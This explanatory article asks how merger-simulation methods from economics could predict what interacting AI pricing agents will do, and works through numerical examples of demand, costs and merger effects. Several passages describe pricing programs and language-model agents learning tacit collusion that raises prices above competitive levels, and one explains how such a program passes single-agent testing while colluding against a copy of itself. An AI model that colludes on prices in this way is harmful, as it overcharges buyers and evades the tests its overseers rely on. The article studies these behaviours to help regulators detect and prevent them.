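# Predicting what interacting AI agents will do before they are deployed

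## Why testing agents one at a time is not enough, and what economists do instead

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal on someone's behalf, such as setting prices or negotiating. Developers mostly test agents one at a time. But when several agents act in the same market, each one's results depend on what the others do, and the group can behave in ways that no test of a single agent would show. Economists who review mergers have a related problem, because they must predict how firms will behave in a market that does not exist yet. They have developed methods for this over several decades, but it is an open question whether those methods would also work for AI agents.

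*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes two online shops that sell the same books. Shoppers can easily compare prices, so margins are thin. Each shop's manager, unaware of the other's plans, hands pricing to a program that tries different pricing rules and keeps the ones that earn more. To add a detail to Harrington's story, suppose each manager tested the program first and it passed because it never sold at a loss and cut its price when a mock rival did. After both programs go live, profits dip slightly. Then prices and profits rise, and both managers decide to keep the software. Neither manager asked for the shops to stop competing on price, and neither could explain how the programs came to do this.

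Harrington's profit table shows how this can happen. Each shop can set a low price or a high one, and the entries give each shop's profit.

| | Shop B prices low | Shop B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A prices low** | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 1 |
| **Shop A prices high** | A earns 1, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by pricing low whether B prices low (2 rather than 1) or high (6 rather than 4), and the same holds for B. So if the shops meet only once, both pricing low is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. This is also the competitive outcome, and each shop earns 2 when both could earn 4 by pricing high.

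But the shops set prices over and over, and a program can make today's price depend on yesterday's. Take the rule "price high if both shops priced high last time, otherwise price low". When both programs follow it and start high, a shop that undercuts earns 6 instead of 4 once, and then 2 instead of 4 in every later period. As long as a program gives the next period's profit at least half the weight of the current one's, undercutting does not pay. Economists call the result tacit collusion: prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. (Harrington's own main example is a milder rule that punishes an undercutter for a single period. With these numbers it barely holds together, since undercutting gains 2 now and loses 2 next time, so a program must value tomorrow's profit fully as much as today's.)

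Suppose an examiner tests that program by itself, against a mock rival that always prices low. It starts high, drops its price in the second period and stays low for good, so the examiner would call it competitive. But when two copies of the program face each other, both start high and never lower their prices. A more careful examiner could vary the mock rival's prices and would find that the program responds to them, but this would not show whether the program is collusive, because a competitive shop also responds to its rival's prices. Harrington's definition takes the other firms' strategies into account by calling a strategy collusive if it produces prices above the competitive level *when all firms adopt it*.

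Combinations of agents can also go wrong in ways that profit nobody. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. By his account, reported by UPI (2011), a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook, and a few hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Either rule is harmless against a fixed price, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $135 book past $23 million in 51 days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Both rules were one-line formulas with no AI. Schwartz (2026) argues that equally simple price-matching programs, which millions of online retailers can switch on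 with a few clicks, can also reliably collude by accident.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". In Werner's (2025) market experiments with pricing algorithms and human sellers, how far competition weakened depended on how many sellers used an algorithm. An agent's good record in one mix of participants is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

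Predicting what agents will do before they are deployed is also more important because we cannot rely on courts to repair the damage afterwards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement between competitors, and Harrington concludes that the managers in his story have not made one. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that no jurisdiction had yet penalised tacit collusion by algorithms that learned it independently.

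### Changing one part of a market and solving it again

The two managers lacked a prediction of what would happen in a market with two AI sellers. That outcome is a counterfactual, an outcome under a condition that nobody has observed. For a merger authority, the counterfactual is the outcome in a market where two former rivals have the same owner.

Extrapolating from past data fails when people react to the change under study. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository. A statistician who compared years with many guards and years with few would find no link between guards and robberies, and might suggest removing the guards. The data are accurate, but they come from years when potential robbers knew about the guards, and some might attempt a robbery if the guards were gone.

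The same problem arises with prices, as an invented example shows. Suppose two bookshops each sell 12 − 2*p* + *r* copies a day, where *p* is the shop's own price in dollars and *r* is its rival's. This formula is the shop's demand, the quantity that buyers take at each set of prices. Each additional copy costs the shop $3, its marginal cost, and the price minus that cost is its markup. In Bertrand competition, each shop sets its own price to maximise its own profit, given the other's price. Each shop's best price is then 4.5 + *r*/4, so both prices settle at $6, where each shop sells 6 copies and makes $18 in profit a day.

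Now one of the shops checks its records. On days when it charged $7.50 and the rival stayed at $6, it sold 3 copies and earned $13.50, so $7.50 looks like a mistake. But the records include no day when the rival also charged $7.50. If both had charged $7.50, each shop would have sold 4.5 copies on average and earned $20.25.

A structural model can make predictions despite the gap in the records. The analyst estimates the buyers' tastes, sellers' costs and sellers' decision rule that produced the observed prices, then changes one of these and solves for the new outcome. If both bookshops have the same owner, and demand and cost stay the same, the most profitable common price is $7.50. Merger simulation applies this method to real markets. The economist Aviv Nevo describes a "front-end" that estimates demand and a "back-end" that uses the estimates to simulate the market after the merger.

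The example also makes an assumption about conduct, the rule by which sellers take account of one another when they set prices. Conduct ranges from full competition to full collusion, and the $6 forecast assumed Bertrand competition. If the shops' programs instead fell into the pattern of reward and punishment from Harrington's story, the price could reach $7.50, raising the markup from $3 to $4.50, without a merger or any change in customers or costs. An analyst who assumed Bertrand competition would then forecast the wrong price, even with perfect estimates of demand and cost. If AI agents change how markets work, conduct is one of the parts of the model that would change.

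Economists disagree about how far to trust models of this kind. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, urged economists who study firms and markets to adopt the design-based methods of other fields, which look for situations in the data that resemble an experiment. Nevo and Whinston (2010), in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, defended structural models as a way to use evidence from past changes to predict the effects of changes that have not happened yet. They also called structural analysis and credible identification "complements", in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *IO vs Labor Economics*. The case for a model is strongest when there are no close precedents, and there are few for markets full of general-purpose AI agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, found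 that companies using agents internally rarely connected them to one another on purpose, and that most customer-facing agents had narrow, tightly controlled jobs.

Nash equilibrium is appealing as a forecast because it describes a "rest point", as Ariel Pakes explains in NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*. Away from equilibrium, at least one firm gains by changing its price, so prices probably keep moving. But Pakes also points out that a market can have several equilibria. When Harrington's booksellers meet repeatedly, permanent low prices are one equilibrium, and high prices under threat of punishment are another. An analyst cannot tell from the theory which one a given pair of programs will reach.

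A market can take years to reach a rest point. Pakes, Ulrich Doraszelski and Gregory Lewis studied the British market for frequency response, a service that keeps the electricity grid stable, after it was deregulated in November 2005. Power companies that had supplied the service at a fixed price now had to bid for the work without knowing how their competitors would bid. Bids rose, then fell, then settled. The researchers knew of no usable model for the chaotic first phase, when bids were rising. In the second phase, the Nash equilibrium prediction dropped almost at once to the level that bids reached only at the end of the phase. Models in which firms learned from their rivals' recent bids did much better. Once bids had settled, Nash equilibrium and the learning models predicted about equally well. The firms had little reason to hurry, since better information would have raised their profits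 by an average of 3.5% at most. A market that AI sellers have just entered seems more similar to the early years of this market than to the later ones.

### From mergers to AI agents

In a paper circulating by January 2018, Harrington proposed judging pricing programs by simulating their behaviour. He argues that courts punish communication between firms because they cannot observe what managers are thinking. When one petrol station matches another's price rise, it may be colluding, or both may be paying more for fuel. A pricing program's strategy, by contrast, can in principle be inspected. Harrington would ban certain pricing rules and have investigators either read a program's code or feed it market data and see what prices it sets. He expects reading the code to fail for programs built on deep learning, whose workings are too complex to trace. Feeding in data is also limited, because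 investigators can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, and a program that keeps learning may have dropped the rule that first raised suspicion.

Harrington leaves it to researchers to work out, using simulations, which rules to ban. They would build an artificial market of the kind that, as he notes, the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke had called a "collusion incubator" in 2016. Learning programs would compete in it under many different conditions, and the researchers would record which runs end in competitive prices and which end in higher ones. They would look for properties that appear in the pricing rules of the high-price runs but not in the others. Then they would ban rules with those properties and repeat the simulations, hoping to see high prices less often and competitive prices undisturbed. To compare possible bans, Harrington divides the probability that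 a ban catches a collusive rule by the probability that it catches a competitive one. A ban that caught 80% of collusive rules and 10% of competitive ones would score 8. A ban on every program that uses rivals' prices would catch nearly all rules of both kinds, so its score would fall towards 1.

Harrington's programme is more limited than merger simulation. He wants to sort pricing rules into lawful and unlawful ones, which doesn't require estimating demand or forecasting prices in a particular market. He also acknowledged that the early simulations had established little. He was "skeptical of anyone who thinks they know" whether programs could learn to collude in an actual market.

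Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think economists cannot simply take an existing economic model and replace "firm" with "AI agent". They grant that the substitution is tempting, because in some experiments language models choose much as a textbook rational agent would. Other experiments cast doubt on whether language models' preferences are stable, and Hadfield and Koh found little work on whether their beliefs are. Designers cannot write down a complete objective for an agent, just as two firms cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what the agent is optimising. Findings about one generation of language models also may not hold for the next.

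Much of that rests on a lack of evidence, so new experiments could weaken it. Their remaining, stronger argument is that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow in equilibrium, because every agent reacts to the others' reactions. In the bookshop example, if both programs price 30 cents above what would be best for them, the resting price rises by 40 cents, because each shop also responds to the other's error. The effect can be larger than this. With the two sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, the reactions were strong enough that no resting price existed. Hadfield and Koh conclude that predicting AI agents in an economy will take new methods and theories, but they do not propose merger simulation as one of them.

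Parts of the transfer have been under way for some time. Researchers have run many experiments in which pricing programs, and more recently language models, compete in simulated markets, and they often compare the resulting prices with the Nash level. Some experiments also test remedies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) includes a simulated regulator, named after Harrington, whose penalties build up while prices stay above the Nash level and fade as they come back down. This regulator acts on prices, whereas Harrington proposed leaving prices free and forbidding certain rules for setting them. The simulated markets also tend to be very simple. As *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, which real competitors have no reason to deploy.

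The complete procedure still seems to be only a proposal. It would mean estimating demand and costs in an actual market, putting the agents that firms intend to use there into the model, publishing a forecast and then checking it. One place to check it might be a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a firm test a product under supervision, for a limited time and on agreed terms. Several competitors would have to enter together, because testing one firm's agent by itself would repeat the booksellers' mistake.

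## How a merger simulation is carried out

In every merger simulation, the analyst models demand, assumes how firms compete, and infers each product's marginal cost from its price. The analyst then updates who owns each product to reflect the merger and solves for the prices that no owner would want to change. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025) call this the standard toolkit in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*.

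An invented market illustrates each step. Three sellers offer one product each, at a price of about 1.370. Each serves about 32.5% of shoppers, and the remaining 2.6% buy nothing. Sellers 1 and 2 plan to merge. Each product costs 1 to supply, but the analyst sees only prices and shares and must work out the cost.

### Modelling demand

The simplest common choice is logit demand. Each shopper scores every product by its quality minus its price, plus a random element of personal taste, and picks the highest score. Buying nothing is also an option, called the outside option. The share of shoppers who choose product *j* is then

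*s*ⱼ = exp((*a*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)/μ) ÷ [exp(*a*₀/μ) + Σₖ exp((*a*ₖ − *p*ₖ)/μ)]

Here *a* is quality, *p* is price, *a*₀ is the value of buying nothing and the sum runs over all the products. The differentiation parameter μ measures how much personal tastes vary. Nearly everyone picks the best deal when μ is small, but many shoppers stay with a favourite that costs more when μ is large. In the example, quality is 2, μ is 0.25 and *a*₀ is 0. Each product's term is exp(0.630/0.25), or about 12.4, and the term for buying nothing is 1. All the terms add up to 38.3, so each product's share is 12.4 ÷ 38.3, or 0.325.

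An analyst with little data can calibrate these numbers by choosing values that reproduce the observed market data. For logit demand, this takes only the market shares, the prices and one firm's markup, as Miller, Remer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Upward Pricing Pressure as a Predictor of Merger Price Effects*. Suppose seller 1's accounts show a markup of 0.370. Under Bertrand competition, μ equals that markup times (1 − *s*₁), or 0.370 × 0.675 = 0.25. Quality follows from the price and the ratio of shoppers who choose the product to those who buy nothing, so seller 1's quality is 1.370 + 0.25 × ln(0.325/0.026), which is 2 after allowing for rounding. Calibration therefore already relies on an assumption about conduct, before the analyst reaches the conduct step.

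With more data, the analyst can estimate demand statistically. Nevo (2000), in *Mergers with Differentiated Products*, used supermarket scanner records for 24 breakfast cereals in 45 American cities over 20 quarters. He added data on advertising spending, the incomes and ages of the population, and each cereal's characteristics, including whether it goes soggy in milk. He also had to assume how much cereal people could have bought in order to calculate a share for the outside option, and he chose one serving per person per day.

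The main difficulty is that companies charge more where a brand is popular, so shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. Nevo dealt with this by using each brand's prices in other cities of the same region. Those prices reflect the brand's costs but, he assumed, not the tastes of the city being studied. News that fibre reduces the risk of cancer would make this assumption false, because it would raise demand for high-fibre cereals in every city at once.

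Logit demand is easy to use, but it treats substitution crudely. When a product's price rises, the shoppers who leave it spread over the other options in proportion to those options' market shares. Leonard and Zona, in *Simulation in Competitive Analysis*, give the example of a sports car enthusiast who would probably look at another sports car if the price of a Ferrari went up. Plain logit would send many such buyers to popular minivans. Random-coefficients logit, which Nevo used, fixes this by letting tastes for each product characteristic differ between people, but it needs data on those characteristics and much more computation.

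Another option is the almost ideal demand system, which models how shoppers divide their spending and estimates from the data how each pair of products interacts. But 24 brands have 576 price effects, counting each brand's effect on itself, and the prices of close substitutes tend to move together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. When Nevo tried a multilevel demand system, the main alternative to his own method, Post's raisin bran and Kellogg's appeared to be complements, like bread and butter, so a simulated merger of the two companies would have lowered the price of both.

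The predicted price rise also depends on the curvature of demand, which is how quickly buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise. Leonard and Zona imagine two firms that each sell 100 units at $2 with a marginal cost of $1. When one firm raises its price by 1%, it loses 2% of its sales and its rival's sales rise by 0.5%. A merger raises prices by about 8% if demand is a straight line, but by 50% if those percentages stay the same at every price. An analyst cannot tell the two cases apart using data from a single moment, though a long record of prices and sales may help.

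Sometimes analysts have no usable prices, for example when supermarket chains sell thousands of items with changing promotions. *Merger Analysis with Latent Price* (Koh, 2025) shows that revenues and percentage margins can be enough to simulate a merger if shoppers divide a fixed budget among products in a logit-like way. The analyst needs these figures for every competitor, or has to estimate the missing margins, and the simulation gives percentage price changes rather than price levels.

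### Inferring costs from prices

The analyst next assumes a form of conduct, usually Bertrand competition. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each unit it still sells but loses the markup on the units it no longer sells. At the most profitable price these two effects cancel out:

*s*ⱼ + (*p*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ) × ∂*s*ⱼ/∂*p*ⱼ = 0

This is the seller's first-order condition. The symbol *c*ⱼ is marginal cost, and ∂*s*ⱼ/∂*p*ⱼ is the rate at which the product's share changes as its own price rises. For logit demand that rate is −*s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)/μ, so the condition simplifies to a formula for the markup:

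*p*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ = μ ÷ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

In the example, the markup is 0.25 ÷ 0.675 = 0.370. Subtracting it from the price of 1.370 leaves a marginal cost of 1. The analyst already knew this for seller 1, whose markup was used in the calibration, but has now calculated the costs of sellers 2 and 3 without seeing their accounts.

Costs inferred this way are only as accurate as the assumption about conduct. If the analyst assumed competition but the sellers were colluding, the analyst would mistake part of their profit for cost. Nevo chose Bertrand competition because his earlier work had found that the margins it implied matched accounting margins better than those implied by other forms of conduct. Leonard and Zona recommend the same kind of check but caution that accountants and economists do not always define cost the same way. They also think analysts should judge an assumption about conduct by how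 well it predicts, even if it looks unrealistic.

The choice of demand model also affects the estimated costs. Plain logit gives all of a company's brands the same markup, which led to some odd cost estimates in Nevo's data. With random coefficients, most of the estimates looked sensible. For instance, Kellogg's Corn Flakes came out slightly cheaper to supply than Frosted Flakes, which are essentially the same flakes with a sugar coating. His estimates cover the full cost of getting a box onto the shelf, including the supermarket's markup, so he also assumed that a merger would not change the companies' dealings with supermarkets.

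### Changing the owner and solving again

The ownership matrix is a grid with a row and a column for each product. An entry is 1 if the row's product and the column's product have the same owner, and 0 otherwise. Before the merger, the only 1s are on the diagonal, because each product has a different owner. The merger of sellers 1 and 2 adds a 1 in row 1, column 2 and another in row 2, column 1.

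Each of these new entries adds a term to a first-order condition. For product 1, the condition becomes

*s*₁ + (*p*₁ − *c*₁) × ∂*s*₁/∂*p*₁ + (*p*₂ − *c*₂) × ∂*s*₂/∂*p*₁ = 0

The last term is the profit that product 2 gains when the price of product 1 rises. Before the merger, this profit went to a competitor, so seller 1 ignored it. In the example, of every 100 shoppers who leave product 1 after a small price rise, 48 go to product 2, 48 go to product 3 and 4 buy nothing. The merged firm keeps the 48 who switch to product 2, so a price rise that was unprofitable before the merger is now profitable.

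For any demand model and any pattern of ownership, the analyst can write all the conditions as one equation:

*p* − *c* = −Ω⁻¹*s*

Here *p*, *c* and *s* are lists of all the prices, costs and shares. The entry in row *j*, column *k* of the matrix Ω is the effect of product *j*'s price on product *k*'s share, multiplied by the matching entry of the ownership matrix. With logit demand, the merged firm's markup on each of its products is μ ÷ (1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂), while seller 3's is still μ ÷ (1 − *s*₃).

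The analyst cannot use the old shares in these formulas, because shares change when prices do. At the old shares, the merged firm's markup would be 0.25 ÷ 0.351 = 0.713, for a price of 1.713. But at that price the firm would lose many of its customers, and the formula would then give a much lower markup. The solution is a set of prices whose resulting shares, when put into the formulas, give those same prices.

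A computer finds it by repeated correction. The most obvious method is to move every price all the way to the formula's value, recalculate the shares and repeat. In this market that fails. The merged firm's price goes to 1.713, 1.368, 2.593 and 1.253, while seller 3's goes to 1.370, 1.675, 1.285 and 4.926, and the swings keep growing. Moving each price only halfway to the formula's value works:

| Round | Sellers 1 and 2: formula | Sellers 1 and 2: new price | Seller 3: formula | Seller 3: new price |
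|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.370 | – | 1.370 |
| 1 | 1.713 | 1.541 | 1.370 | 1.370 |
| 2 | 1.483 | 1.512 | 1.480 | 1.425 |
| 3 | 1.570 | 1.541 | 1.416 | 1.420 |
| 4 | 1.530 | 1.536 | 1.438 | 1.429 |
| 5 | 1.546 | 1.541 | 1.428 | 1.428 |
| 6 | 1.539 | 1.540 | 1.432 | 1.430 |
| 7 | 1.542 | 1.541 | 1.430 | 1.430 |

The merged firm's price settles at about 1.541, 12.5% above the old price, and seller 3's at about 1.430, up 4.4%. Products 1 and 2 now have 26.9% of shoppers each and product 3 has 41.9%, while the share who buy nothing has grown from 2.6% to 4.3%. The two merging sellers together earn 21% more than before, and seller 3, whose only change was to follow part of the price rise, earns 50% more.

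Researchers seldom write this routine themselves. PyBLP, a free package for estimating demand and simulating mergers, rearranges the same conditions and solves them by repeated updating. For logit demand, the rearranged conditions set every markup to μ plus the owner's total profit per shopper. In the example, the merged firm's price then rises through 1.490, 1.512, 1.531 and 1.536 towards the same answer. PyBLP's *Post-Estimation Tutorial* also describes a quicker "partial" simulation, which keeps shares and their responses to price at their pre-merger values. In the example, this method would predict a price of 1.713, a rise of 25%, which is twice the correct figure.

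These results assume that the merger doesn't change costs. Merging firms often argue that it will lower them, and Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, treat the trade-off between market power and efficiency as central to merger assessment. To include a cost saving, the analyst lowers the merged firm's costs before solving the model. If the merger cut the cost of products 1 and 2 by 10%, their price would rise by 8.5% instead of 12.5%. Costs would have to fall by about 34% for prices to stay the same. Estimating the saving is harder than including it, because the best information usually comes from the firms that want to merge.

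Nevo simulated real cereal mergers to predict price rises and the cost savings needed to offset them. When Post bought Nabisco's cereals, the model predicted price rises of 3.1% for Shredded Wheat and 1.5% for Grape Nuts, which a 5% cost saving would have cancelled out. General Mills had tried to buy the same Nabisco brands first but gave up over antitrust concerns. For that deal, the model predicted a 7.5% rise for Shredded Wheat, which only a cost saving of more than 10% would have prevented. Nevo also predicted a 12.2% rise for Chex after General Mills bought it, but reports in *Merger Simulation Research* that a later study found essentially no increase.

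### The shortcut: upward pricing pressure

Authorities review many mergers and cannot simulate all of them. Farrell and Shapiro (2008), in *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers*, proposed a quicker test that uses only information about the merging firms. They suggest thinking of the merged firm as two divisions. Each sale that division 1 wins from division 2 costs the company the markup on product 2, so headquarters could charge division 1 an internal tax for it. The size of this tax is the upward pricing pressure on product 1:

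upward pricing pressure = *D*₁₂ × (*p*₂ − *c*₂)

The diversion ratio *D*₁₂ is the fraction of product 1's lost sales that go to product 2 when product 1's price rises. With logit demand it equals *s*₂ ÷ (1 − *s*₁). In the example it is 0.481, so the pressure is 0.481 × 0.370 = 0.178. Farrell and Shapiro subtract a standard cost saving to allow for efficiencies, using 10% as an illustration. That leaves 0.078, which is above zero, so the merger would get a closer look.

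Farrell and Shapiro meant this as a screen for whether prices would rise. The size of the rise depends on how sellers pass costs on to buyers and how rivals respond, and the formula leaves both out. They describe a way to get from the tax to the full answer, which is to impose the tax, let all prices settle, recalculate the tax at the new prices and repeat. In the example, the tax grows from 0.178 to 0.199. Fewer of product 1's lost customers now go to product 2, but each is worth more because product 2's markup has risen.

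Still, the starting figure of 0.178 is very close to the actual price rise of 0.171. To see how often this happens, Miller and colleagues generated 4,500 random markets with six sellers each and simulated a merger in every one under four demand curves. With logit demand, the typical price rise was 6% and the typical error of upward pricing pressure was 0.6 percentage points. With log-linear demand, where a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of sales, the typical rise was 18% and the typical error was 11 points. But under each of the four true curves, upward pricing pressure had a smaller typical error than at least two of the three simulations that assumed a wrong curve. All of these markets were designed to follow Bertrand competition, so the experiment did not test how upward pricing pressure performs when sellers collude.

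### What would change if AI agents arrived instead

A merger simulation changes ownership and, in its basic form, keeps everything else fixed. If AI agents take over pricing, ownership usually stays the same and other parts of the model change:

| Part of the model | When two firms merge | When AI agents start setting prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One firm now counts the profit from both products | Each agent normally works for one seller, so the matrix stays the same unless an agent also serves a competitor's interests |
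| Marginal cost | The analyst infers it from earlier prices and may subtract a saving | The analyst infers it from prices that people set, then adds any fee per sale for using the agent |
| Demand | Buyers' tastes stay the same | Tastes stay the same if people still do the buying, but the analyst needs new estimates if buyers use agents too |
| Conduct | Sellers follow the same rule as before, usually Bertrand competition | The agents' own way of choosing prices replaces the old rule |
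| Solution | Prices at which every owner's first-order condition holds | Prices at which the agents settle, or a range of prices if they never do |

Renting the same agent software from one company doesn't make two shops one firm, because each copy can still pursue only its own shop's profit. The analyst should change the ownership matrix only if an agent gives weight to the other shop's profit, for example because the supplier designed it to raise the earnings of all its clients. That weight can be partial, and some merger software, such as a package documented on R-universe, already accepts partial ownership shares in the matrix.

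If sellers pay for their agents through a fee on every sale, the fee is part of marginal cost and pushes prices up, while a flat monthly subscription does not affect the most profitable price. The usual way of inferring costs also relies on knowing how sellers behaved when the data were collected. If agents had already brought all three sellers in the example to 2.00, the price a single owner would choose, an analyst who assumed Bertrand competition would infer a marginal cost of 1.67 instead of 1.

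Demand could change a great deal if shoppers also used agents. An agent that compared every offer might make its owner less loyal to any one seller, which in the logit model means a smaller μ. If μ fell by half in the example, the competitive price before any merger would drop from 1.370 to about 1.187. An analyst who reused the old estimate would miss this drop, and could not have predicted it from scanner data on human shoppers.

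Conduct is the hardest part to replace. Bertrand competition gives the analyst an equation for each product, but there may be no equation that describes how a language model or a learning program sets prices. The analyst may have to run the agents themselves inside the model, and how they adjust their prices then becomes part of the forecast. In the three-seller example, moving prices halfway or all the way to the formula's value was only a computing choice, and the analyst could discard the method that failed. But if the merged firm and seller 3 had given pricing to programs that moved all the way each time, the growing price swings would be the correct prediction.

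## How accurate merger simulations have been, and what weight they are given

After a merger, researchers can compare the price change a simulation predicted with the actual change. The simulation uses only data from before the merger, so the outcome cannot influence the prediction. The actual change comes from a merger retrospective, a study that measures how prices changed after a completed merger.

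Prices change for many reasons besides mergers, so a retrospective compares the price change in the affected market with the change in a control group of similar markets that the merger did not affect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares US merger review with the Department of Justice, uses it to assess its economists' forecasting methods. In the three-seller market, the simulation predicted that the merged firm's price would rise by 12.5%. Suppose the price is 9% higher a year later, but the same products have also risen by 3% in regions where the two sellers never competed. The merger's estimated effect is then about 6%, so the forecast was about 6.5 percentage points too high.

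A badly chosen control group can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Competing products in the same market are a poor control, even though they face the same costs and shoppers, because competitors also raise their prices after a merger. In the example, seller 3's price rises by 4.4%. Even if the simulation were exactly right, a researcher who used seller 3 as the control would measure an effect of 8.1% and conclude that the simulation had predicted too large an increase. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, avoided this problem where they could by using places where the merging firms sold almost nothing as the control. A merger between national brands may leave no such place, so their main estimates compare each product's price in the same area before and after the merger, allowing for the brand's existing trend and the season.

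### Tests on single mergers

Craig Peters (2006) tested simulations of six US airline mergers using two demand models. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) summarise his results in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*. The first model was nested logit, which sorts products into groups and lets buyers switch more readily within a group than between groups. Its predictions missed the actual price changes by 11 percentage points on average and were too low for all six mergers. The second model, a more flexible relative of nested logit, missed by 9 points on average and was too high for two of the six. Peters attributed much of the gap to changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed, which the simulations had held fixed.

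Weinberg and Hosken then ran their own test on two mergers that had looked likely to raise prices. One brought the motor oil brands Pennzoil and Quaker State under one owner. In the other, the owner of Mrs. Butterworth's breakfast syrup bought Log Cabin. Both mergers suited simulation because the industries were mature, the products familiar and the brands few enough to estimate how each pair interacted. The researchers estimated linear, logit and almost ideal demand models, then simulated both mergers assuming Bertrand competition.

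The same comparison is possible for two other mergers of consumer brands, Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands and the merger of two painkiller companies in Sweden. *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, by Björnerstedt and Verboven, studies the Swedish merger, which was simulated during the investigation, before anyone knew the outcome.

| Products | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
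|---|---|---|
| Motor oil | Usually under 5% | 4% to 8% |
| Breakfast syrup | Usually 5% to 20% | No increase |
| Tampons | About 1% | 5% to 8% |
| Painkillers in Sweden | 34% | Roughly 35% to 40% |

The simulations ranked motor oil and syrup in the wrong order. An authority that trusted the forecasts and could challenge only one of the two mergers would have picked the harmless one. Weinberg and Hosken found that shifts in buyers' tastes after the mergers explained only a small part of the errors. Marginal costs would have had to change by more than 15% to explain the errors, which the researchers thought implausible given how companies make oil and syrup. *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013), the version published in a journal, still found that the simulations overstated the effect of one merger and understated that of the other.

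The Swedish forecast was much more accurate. But the case was extreme, because the merging companies were the only competitors in the largest segment of the market, so any reasonable model would have predicted a large price rise. It is harder to distinguish a merger that raises prices by 6% from one that doesn't raise them at all. The model also underestimated the response of the other painkiller makers.

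The errors in these tests go in both directions, so an analyst cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount from every forecast. Prices of motor oil and tampons rose by more than predicted, and syrup prices rose by less. Even for airlines, Peters's nested logit forecasts were all too low, while Chiang and colleagues found that the standard method predicted too large a price increase for the merger of American Airlines and US Airways.

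Researchers can also disagree about whether a particular forecast succeeded. Weinberg and Hosken wrote in 2008 that Nevo's simulations of two cereal mergers had come close to the actual price changes. But a later study of one of those mergers, the Chex purchase, did not find the large price rise that Nevo had predicted. Both assessments were of the same forecast, so the researchers must have measured the actual price change differently.

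Weinberg and Hosken defend this way of testing models despite the poor results. Every model simplifies, so with enough data a statistician could reject any model's assumptions. They think a more useful test is how well a model predicts events outside the data used to build it, which need not be mergers. Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard simulated how toilet paper makers would change their prices after a new product arrived, and the simulated changes were fairly close to direct estimates. Christian Rojas used a large increase in the US beer tax to compare different assumptions about conduct. Bertrand competition and a model in which some brewers move first and others follow both predicted the new beer prices well, but models of collusion did not.

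These results are encouraging for using structural models to study changes other than mergers. But toilet paper makers and brewers had the same kind of decision-maker before and after the change, which would not be true if AI agents took over their pricing.

### Getting the size right and getting the ranking right

An authority sometimes needs to know how much a merger will raise prices, for instance to judge whether promised cost savings would offset the harm. At other times it only needs to know which of many proposed mergers to worry about. A method can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

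Suppose three mergers would raise prices by 0%, 2% and 6%, and simulations predict 4%, 8% and 15%. All three forecasts are much too high, but their order is right. An authority that knew about the bias could pick out the most harmful merger by challenging only those with a forecast above 10%.

A forecast can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate on average but not for individual mergers. In their enforcement study, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that completed mergers of US consumer goods makers changed prices by between −0.6% and 1.0% on average, depending on the estimation method. The effects of individual mergers varied far more, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. A forecaster who predicted no change for every merger would have been nearly right on average but could not have identified the harmful ones.

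The traditional way to tell mergers apart is to measure concentration, the extent to which a few firms dominate a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does this by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares in percentage points. Three sellers with a third of the market each give an index of about 3,333. If two of them merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, about 2,222, to 5,556. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, as Popiel (2026), in *Media Merger Simulator*, sets out, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition in either of two situations:

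- the index ends above 1,800 after rising by more than 100
- the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index has risen by more than 100.

Concentration thresholds need very little data, but they treat all products in a market as equally close substitutes. Two makers of sports cars could merge with little effect on the concentration index for all cars, even if many of their customers consider no other brand. Methods based on diversion ratios are meant to catch such cases. Christopher Garmon tested several of them on hospitals in a 2017 paper, which the FTC summarises. He estimated how prices changed after 28 hospital mergers, compared with control hospitals, then checked which methods would have flagged the mergers that raised prices. Upward pricing pressure and willingness to pay, which estimates how much patients value having a hospital in their insurer's network, both did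 better than traditional measures of concentration. Garmon tested these methods as screens for deciding which mergers deserve a closer look, so his results mainly show how well they rank mergers.

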